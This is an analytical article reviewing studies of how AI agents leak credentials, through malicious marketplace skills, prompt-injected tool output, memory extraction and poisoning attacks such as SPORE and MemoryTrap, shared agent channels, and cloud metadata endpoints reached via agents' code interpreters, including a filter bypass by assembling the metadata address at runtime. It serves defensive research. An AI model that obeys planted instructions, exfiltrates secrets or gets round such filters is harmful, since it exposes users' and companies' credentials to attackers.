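A sandbox can't establish why a skill leaks. In 91 cases, a skill leaked reliably in ordinary runs and also in hostile ones. After reading the code and documentation, the reviewers judged 19 of these careless and 72 malicious. They agreed well with one another, but they could still mistake a theft disguised as a forgotten debugging line for carelessness.

Other skills are more clearly malicious. One was presented as a cryptocurrency trading tool but contained an encoded command that downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. The program imitated a macOS password window and watched the clipboard for keys. Another had a script hidden in its SVG logo to collect cookies and other stored data if the agent's browser displayed the image. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a separate study, examined 82 malicious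 skills with innocent cover stories and found that 35 were mainly meant to steal credentials.

A malicious script can read a key and send it out by itself, without using the context window or needing the model to follow hostile instructions. Removing secrets from printed output would not stop this, but keeping unneeded keys out of the script's reach or blocking its connection to the attacker would. A careless skill only exposes the secret, and someone else still has to steal it.

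### What "immediately exploitable" means

The study's abstract states that 89.6% of leaked credentials are immediately exploitable, but the percentage is actually a share of skills. Of the 520 skills, 466 exposed a credential while running, and an attacker needed no special privileges to get it. The other 54 contained hard-coded credentials that didn't appear when the skill ran. Those are hardly safer, since anyone can read them in the published code.

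"Exploitable" here means that an attacker could obtain the credential. The sandbox used fake credentials, so these runs couldn't show what an attacker could have done with real ones.

Chen and colleagues also describe the 466 skills as leaking during normal execution. Yet 237 of the 520 leaked only when they processed hostile text, which leaves 283 (54%) that leaked reliably without an attack. The two statements are compatible only if normal execution includes reading a hostile page during ordinary work. That happens to agents, but most people would take "normal execution" to mean that no attacker was involved.

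The skill may also not have been the cause in all 237 cases. The researchers put fake keys in environment variables and gave the job to an agent with shell access. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction, it could have printed the variables itself, as Devin did. The study describes no comparison run with the same hostile text but without the skill.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did separate the two in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. They tried to get an agent to run an attacker's command through 200 skills with suspected coding flaws. The command ran in 97 cases, but in 95 of them the agent's own shell executed it before the skill started. They used gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, and a different attack, so the proportion may not carry over to the 237 skills. The result still suggests that some of those leaks would have happened with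 any skill or without one.

### Copies that keep a secret alive

After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hard-coded credentials. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, because GitHub doesn't delete a key from forks when a developer deletes it from the original repository.

Malicious code survives in the same way. When someone reported the cryptocurrency skill, the maintainers banned its publisher, and a search for the skill's name found four remaining forks. Such a search can miss copies with other names. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

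Many copies are made without forking: people duplicate a SKILL.md file, rename it, translate it or change part of the code, and publish the result as their own. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Registries keep no record of this copying, so a developer who discovers a leak has no list of people to warn.

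A hard-coded key belongs to the developer's account, so the developer can revoke it and make every copy useless without having to find them. A forgotten debugging line is harder to deal with because it prints the token of whoever runs the skill. Even if the room-booking developer deleted the line, a renamed copy of the skill would still print the tokens of people the developer doesn't know. Each of them would have to update or remove the copy and replace their own token. Chen and colleagues give no repair rate for the 352 skills with this kind of leak, which far outnumber the 107 with hard-coded credentials.

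### A much lower count on another marketplace

Li and colleagues looked for printed credentials in all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub, another marketplace, in March 2026. Their software flagged 2,511 skills in which a possible secret reached a print statement. In 433 of these, nearby code mentioned a credential. A manual check of the 433 confirmed only 22 leaks; the rest printed things like a host name, the name of a key or a masked version of it. A sample of the remaining flagged skills suggested about 125 more leaks.

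Together that would be about 0.3% of the skills on ClawHub, compared with 2.1% of the SkillsMP sample for information exposure. The studies covered different marketplaces and used different methods. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, which can reveal secrets that appear only at run time, whereas Li and colleagues relied on reading the code and describe their confirmed count as a lower bound. Part of the gap may also come from the hostile runs, if the agent rather than the skill revealed the key. Printed secrets seem to be uncommon in skills, but it is unclear from these studies how uncommon.

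The SkillsMP study probably missed leaks too. Its code filter checked one function at a time and didn't track a secret once the code copied it into another variable. In five of the six leaks in Li and colleagues' ClawHub sample, the code read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it. The SkillsMP study's sandbox also stopped each run after two minutes, so slow or dormant code may never have executed. SkillsMP now has roughly ten times as many skills as it did in February, and the study's sample can't represent the newer ones.

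### Masking the output

Both groups recommend that the harness remove secrets from a script's output before the model receives it. This would protect users of skills that print secrets, including renamed copies, without waiting for their developers to fix them. Some harnesses already mask certain credentials. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), they differ in which formats they recognise, and every agent in its test setup received at least one credential in full.

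Masking can also break the agent's work. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, found that agents completed only 2.5% of tasks when ordinary redaction replaced private details with placeholders. Their tool instead substitutes a fake secret in the same format and restores the real one only on the user's machine. It missed none of the 852 planted credentials, and the agents did nearly as well as with the original text. The tests used controlled transcripts of work on code repositories, so the tool might still miss a token that a skill prints in an unfamiliar format.

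The harness also has to mask the output before saving it, because a token left in a log or in the agent's memory can return to the context window in a later session.

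## Agent memory and state shared between agents

An access token in the context window normally disappears when the session ends, but if it is saved to the agent's memory, it can reappear in a later session, sometimes for another user or another agent.

### How a token comes back

The simplest kind of memory is a file of notes. Claude Code keeps files named MEMORY.md, and in the version that Cisco tested, the harness loaded their first 200 lines into the system prompt. A credential in those lines would be in the context window from the first step of every session.

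When an agent's memory is larger, the harness has to search it. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a design in which each record pairs a user's past request with the agent's solution. When a new request arrives, the harness scores every stored request by its similarity to the new one and puts a small number of the best matches, such as three or four, into the context window as worked examples. If the new solution succeeds, the harness may save it too.

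Harnesses can measure the similarity of texts in different ways. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so it depends mostly on length and wording. Cosine similarity compares meaning, using an embedding model that converts each text into a list of numbers. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Reset my password" and "I can't log in" share few characters but would probably have a high cosine similarity.

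Suppose a developer pastes a database token into the chat and asks for a script that connects to the test database. The agent writes the token into the script, the script works, and the harness saves the request and the solution. Three weeks later, a colleague who uses the same agent asks for a script to count the rows in the test database. The harness searches for saved text that resembles the new request, finds the old request among the closest matches, and loads it with its solution. The colleague's session now contains the token, although the colleague neither asked for it nor knew it existed.

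Some memories store more than requests and solutions. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the harness saves each input to the model, which can be a tool's response, with the action that followed. Harnesses feed printed output into the context window, as Chen and colleagues found with skills, so a token that a script prints can enter this kind of memory without anyone typing it. The harness also searches memory again after each tool response, so a tool's output affects which records the search returns.

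### Extracting records with ordinary requests

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker with no access to an agent's memory database could get its contents by talking to the agent. In their attack, called MEXTRA (for memory extraction), the attacker could send requests and see the results, but knew only the agent's general purpose.

They attacked two agents, each running on GPT-4o with 200 records in memory. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing and running code. It retrieves four records from its memory by edit distance. RAP, which they set up as a shopping agent on a simulated website, retrieves three by cosine similarity.

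An attacking request asks for the earlier requests that the harness has just loaded and specifies an output that suits the agent's normal work. For example, a shopping agent such as RAP clicks and searches instead of writing answers, so the attacker has it enter the old requests in the site's search box. Thirty attacking requests recovered 26 records from RAP when they specified the output this way, and 6 when they didn't. EHRAgent can return text through its code, and the attack recovered 50 records from it with the output specified and 36 without.

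Each request can expose at most k records, so 30 requests could have exposed up to 120 records from EHRAgent and 90 from RAP. The attack fell well short of both limits, mainly because similar requests kept retrieving the same records. The 30 requests loaded only 55 different records into EHRAgent's context window and 27 into RAP's. The agents revealed nearly all of the records that were loaded.

The choice of similarity measure had a large effect on the number of records recovered. When Wang and colleagues switched EHRAgent from edit distance to cosine similarity, the number fell from 50 to 20. Switching RAP from cosine similarity to edit distance raised it from 26 to 46. Cosine similarity tends to match requests for the same thing with the same records, because the requests have similar meanings. An attacker who knows this can add a different topic to each request. With 50 requests, this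 raised the number of records that RAP retrieved from 35 to 84, although the agent returned a smaller share of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger memory carries a higher risk, since the attack generally recovered more records from it. For EHRAgent, the number rose from 31 with 50 records in memory to 59 with 500, but the share of the memory that leaked fell from 62% to 12%. The share is the better measure of the risk to one particular token. If one record in 50 held a token and every record were equally likely to leak, the attack would recover on average about 0.6 tokens from the small memory, which holds one, and 1.2 from the large memory, which holds ten.

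### Whether this would work for tokens

The recovered records were users' requests, not credentials. EHRAgent's records came from a public collection of hospital data, and RAP's came from a shopping benchmark. The attack could recover a token only if several other conditions were also met.

An attack that collects only stored requests, as MEXTRA did, will miss a token that appears only in the agent's solutions. MEXTRA left out the solutions on the reasoning that an attacker could easily reproduce them from the requests, but asking the agent to solve the same problem again won't recreate a random string. To get the token, the attacker would have to ask for the solutions as well.

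The harness must also have stored the token exactly, because one wrong character makes it useless. Some harnesses summarise a conversation before saving it. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, records from a memory that summarised had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals, compared with 1.00 for a memory that stored the text unchanged. That much rewording can still leave a patient's diagnosis intact.

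The attacker must share the agent's memory with the token's owner. The agents in the MEXTRA tests stored all users' records together, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separating users would limit the attack. The model must also repeat the token, which some models would refuse to do, and the token must still work.

An attacker who wants a token needs to recover only one record that contains one, and can ask about likely subjects for such a record, such as failed logins or deployment scripts. MEXTRA measured how much of a memory an attacker could collect without looking for anything in particular, so its results are of little use for judging a targeted search.

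### Getting past separation by user

According to Gao and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 bind each user's memory to an identifier that no other user can access. A MEXTRA attacker on such a system would retrieve only their own records. But the agent may still include information from memory in what it sends to tools. For example, an agent that books a medical appointment may disclose the patient's condition to the booking service.

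Gao and colleagues built an attack called SPORE that uses a malicious tool. The tool's developer publishes something useful, such as a weather service, and later changes what the server returns. When a user asks about the weather, the tool's first response contains an instruction to call the tool again and include the conversation so far. Each later response contains only a topic. The harness searches the user's memory for that topic, and the agent passes the results to the tool in its next call. Keeping users' records separate does not stop the attack, because the agent sends the user's own records to the tool.

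Keeping the instruction apart from the topics makes the search much more effective. If every response contained both, the instruction would influence the similarity scores and the harness would keep retrieving the same records. SPORE recovered 80.0% of 200 medical records from an agent running on GPT-5-mini, compared with 30.0% for the best earlier method, adapted to work through a tool. This result assumes 200 user requests that call the tool, which is realistic for a search engine but not for most tools. With 20 such requests, SPORE recovered 47.0%.

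The attack was noticeable. In the test with 200 requests, only 61.5% of users' questions got a proper answer, and the others ended in an error because the attack used up the limited number of tool calls. Gao and colleagues also tested the attack on two commercial platforms for building agents, Dify and Coze, using their own test data. The six configurations leaked between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. Only three leaked more than half, although Gao and colleagues write that most did.

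Gao and colleagues tested two defences against the strongest version of the attack. An instruction in the system prompt never to transmit private data reduced the share of data recovered from 80.0% to 32.5%. A second model that inspected tool responses for hostile instructions reduced it to 54.0%. They had used an automated search to find wording that got past such safeguards, and they recommend a control that doesn't depend on language, in which the platform would label records by sensitivity and let each tool receive only the kinds it needs. A weather service, for example, would get a city but no medical history. They haven't tested this control, and the records in their experiments contained no credentials.

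### Memory poisoning

An attacker can also plant hostile text in an agent's memory, which is called memory poisoning. The text takes effect when a later session loads it, and by then the user may have closed the page or removed the tool it came from.

SPORE uses this to continue after a single call to the malicious tool. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool has it save an instruction among some ordinary-looking text about the user's plans. When the user asks about their plans in a later session, the harness retrieves the text and the extraction starts again. One call followed by 200 such questions, all closely related to the planted text, exposed 76.5% of the records. Questions with little similarity to the text still exposed 42.0%. Summarising the memory offered little protection, since an instruction, unlike a token, can be reworded and still work. The attack recovered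 69.5% of records from the memory that rewrote its contents.

The attack on Claude Code that Cisco disclosed in 2026 put hostile text into memory without relying on the model to write it there. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, calls it MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software security risks. A user asked Claude to set up a project from a repository, and Claude offered to install the packages the project needed. The user approved. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, and here the script was the attacker's.

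The script overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the computer. It also changed Claude Code's global settings to add a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. The hook ran before each of the user's prompts and added its output to the context window. The script also changed the user's shell to turn automatic memory back on whenever Claude Code started, in case the user had switched it off. The changes affected every project and survived a restart.

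Habler and his colleague Amy Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it on every prompt. They then planted false security rules and asked where to store an API key. Claude gave no warning and recommended a source file that the developer would commit to the repository. It also advised against environment variables and offered to create the files.

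This attack leads the developer to put a credential where others can find it, rather than reading the credential directly. If the repository is public, the attacker can find it there. The installation script ran with the user's permissions, so it could have stolen keys itself, but only those on the computer that day. Bad advice in memory also affects keys that the developer creates months later, after deleting the package.

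Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, so that they no longer carry the authority of the agent's basic instructions. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem. The hook remains a separate route into the context window. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is partly reasonable, because an attacker who can run programs as the user can do worse things than edit the agent's memories. But a developer who finds a malicious package will probably delete it and replace the stolen keys without thinking to check the agent's memory files.

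Habler argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that organisations should govern memory as they govern secrets and identities. The article describes one poisoned record spreading across sessions, users and subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). In Cisco's demonstration, the record spread across projects and sessions on one computer. Other people would be affected if they shared the memory or used the insecure code.

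### Credentials in agents' messages

Agents that work together exchange messages and use common files or databases. Kenney and colleagues contrast this with a conventional application, which confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. Anyone who breaks into the agents' shared storage can read the credentials in it.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key is safe to publish if the database checks which rows each visitor may see, which is called row-level security. Moltbook's database had no such checks, so the key gave anyone full access.

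Moltbook's database held login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained OpenAI keys in plain text and in the correct format. Wiz says users shared them believing the messages were private. It isn't clear how many of these messages agents wrote on their own. Moltbook couldn't tell an agent from a person using a script, and only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million accounts.

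Wiz contacted Moltbook late on 31 January, and Moltbook closed access to the private messages within two and a half hours. Write access took slightly longer to close. Until then, anyone could have edited a post to inject prompts into the thousands of agents that might read it. Fixing the database couldn't revoke any OpenAI key that someone had already copied, and the key's owner had no reason to suspect that a fault on Moltbook had exposed it.

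### How much agents tell one another

Moltbook's conversations leaked because of a configuration error. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much sensitive information agents themselves put into shared channels. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents had access to 29 sensitive fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, but needed only three for the task. Any other field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak.

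The researchers ran each scenario with one agent and again with two, a coordinator that assigns work and a worker that does it. They used five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and obtained 4,979 complete pairs of runs. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one field leaked.

| Channel | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
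| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The final answer leaked less with two agents, possibly because the coordinator's instructions were more structured. But in 41.7% of the runs, information leaked into the messages or memory and not into the final answer, so a company that checked only final answers would have missed it.

All five models leaked more in messages than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, at 28.1% in messages and 3.3% in final answers, and Mistral Large had the highest, at 96.2% and 47.5%. Leaks usually happened because one agent gave another the whole context of a task when the other needed only part of it.

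Hostile text made little difference to these rates. Half of the scenarios included an attack, but messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without one and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but the main test's rate was just as high without attacks, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps the choice of tasks. The figure of 68.8% therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of agents in general.

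These rates also can't be applied directly to credentials. The scenarios used personal and business data, and a leak here means that a trusted agent received more data than it needed, not that an outsider obtained the data. Of 226 leaks that the researchers sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient was being treated for diabetes, and a paraphrased token can't be used to log in. The other 42 were exact markers or structured identifiers, which are closer to tokens in form. However, a coordinator may have a better reason to pass on a token than a diagnosis, since the worker can't call a service without a token.

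### A token that reaches the wrong agent

Suppose a company runs two agents that share a board of notes. The release agent publishes the company's software. It holds a release token, reads only the company's own code and can connect only to the package registry. The support agent holds no valuable credential, but it reads whatever people post on a public forum and can reply to their questions.

Neither agent alone meets the three conditions for theft. The release agent can read a secret, but strangers can't easily steer it and it has nowhere to send the secret. Strangers can steer the support agent and it can post in public, but it has no secret worth taking.

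The registry rejects a release. The publishing tool prints the failed request, including the token, and the release agent copies the full error to the board so that another agent can continue the work. The next day, an attacker posts on the forum to ask why the new version is missing, and hides an instruction in the post to quote the latest release error. The support agent searches the board, finds the note and posts it on the forum. The attacker can now use the token to publish a malicious version of the software under the company's name.

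Each agent used only the access it had. The company had assessed each agent's permissions separately and treated the board as a convenience, although the board connected an agent that held a secret to one that strangers could steer.

The board can also pass an attack from the support agent to the release agent. If the release agent reads the support agent's notes, a malicious forum post can reach it looking like a message from another agent. OpenAI's Codex workflow had this weakness because one run could leave instructions for the next in a shared folder.

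### Separation by agent and by tool

Separation by user wouldn't have stopped this theft, because both agents work for the same company and the board would treat them as the same user. The board has to identify which agent is making each request. It could then return release notes only to the release agent, just as row-level security returns only the rows a visitor may see. The database enforces this kind of rule, so a hostile forum post can't override it.

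Giving agents separate roles isn't enough to prevent leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a configuration that gave agents separate roles but didn't restrict what they could tell one another. On a smaller set of scenarios without attacks, it reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 22%, but leaks in messages and memory fell only from 31% to 28%.

Strict separation can stop agents from finishing their work, because some tasks depend on shared notes. In 50 scenarios chosen to measure this, agents that could share no sensitive data completed only 35% to 65% of their tasks. A company would do better to decide which fields each agent needs and share only those. The support agent might see that a release failed and when the next attempt is due, but not the error itself.

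A rule that limits what a memory search returns also has to cover the files where the memory is stored. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, notes that agents often keep their memory and credentials in the same file system, with the keys in a plain configuration file. A malicious tool inherits the agent's access to that file system, so it could open the memory database directly and bypass the search limit. Preventing this would require running the tool under its own user account or in a sandbox.

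### Redaction before writing

Many companies already filter what an agent shows its users. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that filtering the final answer cut leaks there from 48% to 1%, but the rate in messages and memory stayed at 31% because the filter never inspected them. A privacy instruction in the prompt cut leaks to 19% in answers, but only to 29% in messages and memory.

A filter for the internal channels checked each message and each write to memory, and masked any field that the channel wasn't supposed to carry. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required the agents to share the masked information.

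The filter was given a list of each scenario's sensitive fields, which a real filter would not have. A real filter would have to recognise tokens by their format, which is easier than recognising a paraphrased diagnosis. It should catch tokens that follow a known pattern, but formats vary, and the encoding trick that defeated Copilot's secret scanner would work here too. In the release example, no attacker was involved when the note was written, so the token was in its ordinary form and a simple filter would probably have masked it. The note would have been just as useful without the token, because the next agent only needed to know why the registry had rejected the release.

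Tokens should be masked before they are written to memory or logs. Masking a token only when an agent retrieves it would leave the original in the database, its backups and any other copy, where a tool that reads the files directly could still find it. In a sample of 100 scenarios for each model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents' logs leaked more often than the data agents sent to tools, which leaked at rates between 62% and 86%.

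### Expiry

A memory system can delete records after a set time. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend limits on how long companies keep agents' internal communications, but they didn't test any. Gao and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence for such limits. With one call to the malicious tool, their attack recovered 14.0% of the records when the planted instruction lasted only for the session and 76.5% when it stayed in long-term memory. The comparison isn't exact, because the later questions in the second test were chosen to match the planted text. Still, it suggests that much of the theft happens after the session in which the instruction was planted.

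Deleting old records from an agent's memory gives limited protection against token theft. In the MEXTRA tests, each record in a small memory was more likely to leak than each record in a large one. A shorter retention period leaves fewer tokens in memory, but each may be easier to extract. The remaining tokens are also the most recent, so they are the most likely to still work.

The token's own lifetime matters more. If the release token had expired an hour after the release agent received it, the note on the board would have been harmless by the next day, even if the company never found it. This works only if the agent can get a new token without keeping a long-lived one to request it, because the harness could save that one to memory too.

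## Cloud metadata endpoints reached through agents on Google Cloud and AWS

A program that uses short-lived tokens must be able to get new ones. On a cloud machine, it can request them from the metadata endpoint, a local address that an agent running on the same machine can often reach too.

### How a program gets credentials from its machine

On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, an administrator can attach a role to a virtual machine. A role is an identity with a set of permissions, such as permission to read the files in one storage bucket. Google Cloud uses service accounts for the same purpose. Suppose a company runs a reporting program on a virtual machine whose role allows it to read last month's invoices. The program requests the role's temporary credentials from the metadata endpoint and uses them to fetch the invoices from the storage service. It requests new credentials shortly before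 the old ones expire.

This arrangement saves administrators from copying a key to each machine, as AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* points out, but the endpoint doesn't check which program sent a request. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques, says anyone who can access the machine can use the endpoint.

The reporting program, an old debugging script and a command that a model has just written would all receive the same credentials. A thief can also use these credentials outside the machine, according to Datadog's *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service*.

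Ullrich (2026), in *Simple Scans for Cloud Metadata Service*, explains that cloud providers typically put the metadata endpoint at 169.254.169.254, which belongs to a range whose traffic routers must not forward. An outsider therefore can't contact the endpoint directly and has to get a program on the machine to send the request, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

An attacker may be able to reach the metadata endpoint using only an agent's tool for reading web pages. If hostile text presents the metadata address as an ordinary web page, the tool sends the request from the cloud machine and the response enters the agent's context window. *Old Bug, New Delivery* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which researchers gave the address directly to MarkItDown, a tool that converts files and web pages into text for language models. MarkItDown returned the credentials of the machine's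 AWS role.

This attack works only if the tool runs on a machine that has a role. If the model's provider fetches web pages from its own servers, the request comes from machines that don't have the customer's credentials.

The technique is much older than agents. Ullrich says the theft from the bank Capital One is probably the best-known breach involving a metadata service. In August 2026 he recorded a widespread scan that sent the metadata address to web servers without targeting any particular flaw, apparently in the hope that one would fetch it.

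### What session tokens and required headers stop

AWS calls its endpoint the Instance Metadata Service, or IMDS. In version 1, a program sends a single GET request, the kind a browser sends to open a page, and the service answers. Amazon introduced version 2 after the Capital One breach. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* explains that the program must first send a PUT request, which normally uploads data, to get a session token. It must then include the token in every GET request. The token can last from one second to six hours, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*.

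Requiring a session token defeats most SSRF because the attacker usually controls only the address. A simple page reader sends GET requests with the same standard headers (labelled fields that accompany a request), so it can't ask for a token or present one. Ullrich considers SSRF highly unlikely to succeed against version 2.

AWS has added smaller checks too. AWS's *IMDS versions on a Snowball Edge*, about a portable device that runs AWS services, describes one that rejects a token request if a header shows that a proxy forwarded it. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* describes a hop limit, which is the number of network steps that the response carrying the token may take. With a limit of 1, the token normally reaches programs on the machine itself but not those in a container with its own network. (A container runs a program with its own files and processes on a shared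 machine.)

A hop limit of 1 could therefore stop an agent's code interpreter, a tool that runs code the model has written, from getting the token, since these tools usually run in containers. But AWS warns that this limit can cause problems for containers. Amazon Linux 2023 requires version 2 of the metadata service by default but sets the hop limit to 2 so that programs in containers can use the service, and this also gives access to model-written code running there.

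Google's metadata service requires one fixed header on each request instead of a token exchange. This blocks most basic SSRF, as *Cloud Instance Metadata Endpoints* notes, but the header isn't secret, so it stops only tools that can't add it.

Neither method identifies the program making the request. Nobody has to deliver the token on AWS, which AWS presents as a convenience: "the software gets it for itself with the PUT request." An agent with a shell or a code interpreter can run software that does this. The table shows what an attacker can normally reach on a machine that has a role and an open endpoint, provided the agent receives the response.

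| What the attacker controls | AWS, session token optional | AWS, session token required | Google, header required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the address that a tool fetches | Credentials | Nothing | Nothing |
| The address, the kind of request and its headers | Credentials | Credentials | Credentials |
| Code that runs on the machine | Credentials | Credentials | Credentials |

### An investment assistant built on two frameworks

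Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the attack in the last row of the table on Google Cloud in May 2025. It built two versions of an investment assistant with the same instructions, models and tools, one in CrewAI and one in AutoGen, which are both open-source frameworks for multi-agent applications. Unit 42 tried nine attack scenarios on each version.

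The user talks to an orchestration agent, which passes work to two others. A news agent searches the web and reads pages. A stock agent looks up prices, buys and sells shares, and uses a code interpreter to plot the performance of the user's portfolio. The interpreter runs Python in a container on a Google Cloud virtual machine.

In the scenario where a credential was stolen, the attacker was an ordinary user of the assistant, as in the METR theft. The attacker asked for information from the metadata service. The orchestration agent passed the request to the stock agent, whose interpreter ran code that queried the service with the header Google requires. The service returned an access token for the virtual machine's service account. Since the attacker was the user, the token could reach them in the assistant's reply.

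A thief with this token could impersonate the agent or its tools to other Google Cloud services, within the limits of the service account's permissions. Unit 42 warns that the thief might then be able to compromise the underlying cloud infrastructure, but the test went no further than obtaining the token.

In a related scenario, the interpreter stole credential files from a folder that the machine shared with the container. That attack depended on someone mistakenly putting credentials in the shared folder. The metadata attack required no such mistake, because the machine had a service account, as cloud machines commonly do, and the container could reach the endpoint.

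Unit 42 also got the news agent's page reader to open a private web server on the internal network by asking the assistant to read a "news" site at that address. Unit 42 used the interpreter, not the reader, to get the token. A reader that sends only plain GET requests would not have sent the header Google requires, but it could have been enough on an AWS machine where the session token was optional.

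Unit 42 says that neither CrewAI nor AutoGen is vulnerable and attributes the attacks to insecure design and badly configured tools. This is convincing for the token theft. The framework routes the request to an agent, but the theft requires only an interpreter that runs the model's code and a network that lets the code reach the endpoint. Unit 42 gives no success rates, so the test doesn't show how often a model would carry out such a request.

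Unit 42 recommends three defences against this attack: stricter prompts, filters on the agent's inputs and outputs, and a tighter sandbox around the interpreter. It acknowledges that attackers can get past stricter prompts, and its parent company sells a content filter. The tighter sandbox is the strongest defence. It would let the container connect only to the outside domains it needs, and block the metadata endpoint and private addresses. Plotting a portfolio doesn't require access to either, so the block wouldn't affect the user.

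### What a Vertex AI agent's token opened

The damage from a stolen token depends on the account behind it. Unit 42's 2026 study *Double Agents* examined this on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building AI applications. The researchers wrote an agent with Google's development kit and deployed it on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs agents for customers. They gave the agent a tool that queried the metadata service and returned whatever it found, so any call to the agent produced an access token.

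The researchers built the malicious tool into the agent themselves, so the study involved no prompt injection. It shows what code inside a deployed agent can reach, but doesn't measure how easily an outsider could steer a well-meant agent. A realistic attack would resemble the malicious skills on SkillsMP. Someone would publish a ready-made agent that does a useful job, and a company would deploy it without examining its tools.

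The token belonged to a service agent, which is Google's term for an account it manages so that one of its services can reach the resources it needs. A service agent is not an AI agent. Google had given this account its permissions by default. The table shows what the researchers could do with the token.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| All storage buckets in the customer's own project | They could list and read everything |
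| Google's private software images for running Vertex AI agents | They downloaded several and found others they hadn't known about |
| Storage in the Google-managed project that ran this agent | They read its deployment files, which named internal Google projects and buckets |
| A restricted Google bucket named in those files | Google's permissions kept them out |
| Gmail, Calendar and Drive | The token's scopes included them, but the account had no permission to use them by default |
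| Google's production images | Google confirmed that the account can't change them |

The first result matters most to customers. If a company deployed an agent to answer questions about one set of product manuals, anyone who obtained the agent's token could read every file in the project's storage, including files unrelated to the agent. The customer wouldn't have caused this by misconfiguring permissions, since the access came with the product.

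The stolen token gave access to repositories that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open, and the images downloaded from them contained Google's own code for running agents. Unit 42 argues that this code could help an attacker look for further flaws, but doesn't report finding any this way.

The token couldn't access data in Gmail, Calendar or Drive because Google checks both a token's scopes, which determine the services it can be used with, and the account's permissions, which determine what it can do there. The default scopes were very broad and customers couldn't edit them, so only the missing permissions protected a company's mail and documents. An administrator who later gave this account access to Drive would remove that protection for the company's documents, perhaps without knowing how broad the scopes were.

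After Unit 42 reported its findings, Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with their own service account, limited to what the agent needs. Google has since changed how its kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. But Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default account's permissions, so customers who haven't read the documentation may still be running agents with broad access to storage.

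### A sandbox with credentials inside it

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for building and running agents. Its Runtime component runs the customer's agent, Code Interpreter runs code an agent has written, and Browser lets an agent use websites. Each session gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine that exists only for that session. Every microVM has a metadata service similar to the one on a full AWS machine. When a customer attaches an execution role to one of these components, the metadata service provides the role's credentials.

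AWS originally described Code Interpreter's sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external network access." Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* (2025) tested whether the mode protected the role's credentials. Code in the sandbox could still open files in S3, AWS's storage service, through S3's normal interface, which requires credentials. Sonrai concluded that the code could get the role's credentials from somewhere, and looked for them at the metadata address.

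Sonrai's first requests failed because AWS rejected submitted code containing certain text typical of a metadata request. Such a filter can't recognise an address that the code assembles at runtime, so Sonrai easily got past it. The metadata service then returned the credentials.

The sandbox blocked connections to most AWS services, so code running there couldn't use the role's permissions for those services. But Code Interpreter returns the code's output to whoever submitted the code, so Sonrai could get the role's credentials from that output without the sandbox needing an internet connection. Sonrai then used them from its own computer to call an AWS service that the sandbox couldn't reach.

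In this test, the attacker already had permission in the customer's AWS account to run code in the interpreter, and gained the permissions of the interpreter's role. An attacker without an AWS login would have to get an agent to run the same code, for example by giving it hostile text. The output would then go into the agent's context window, and the attacker would still need a way to get it out. Sonrai didn't test this.

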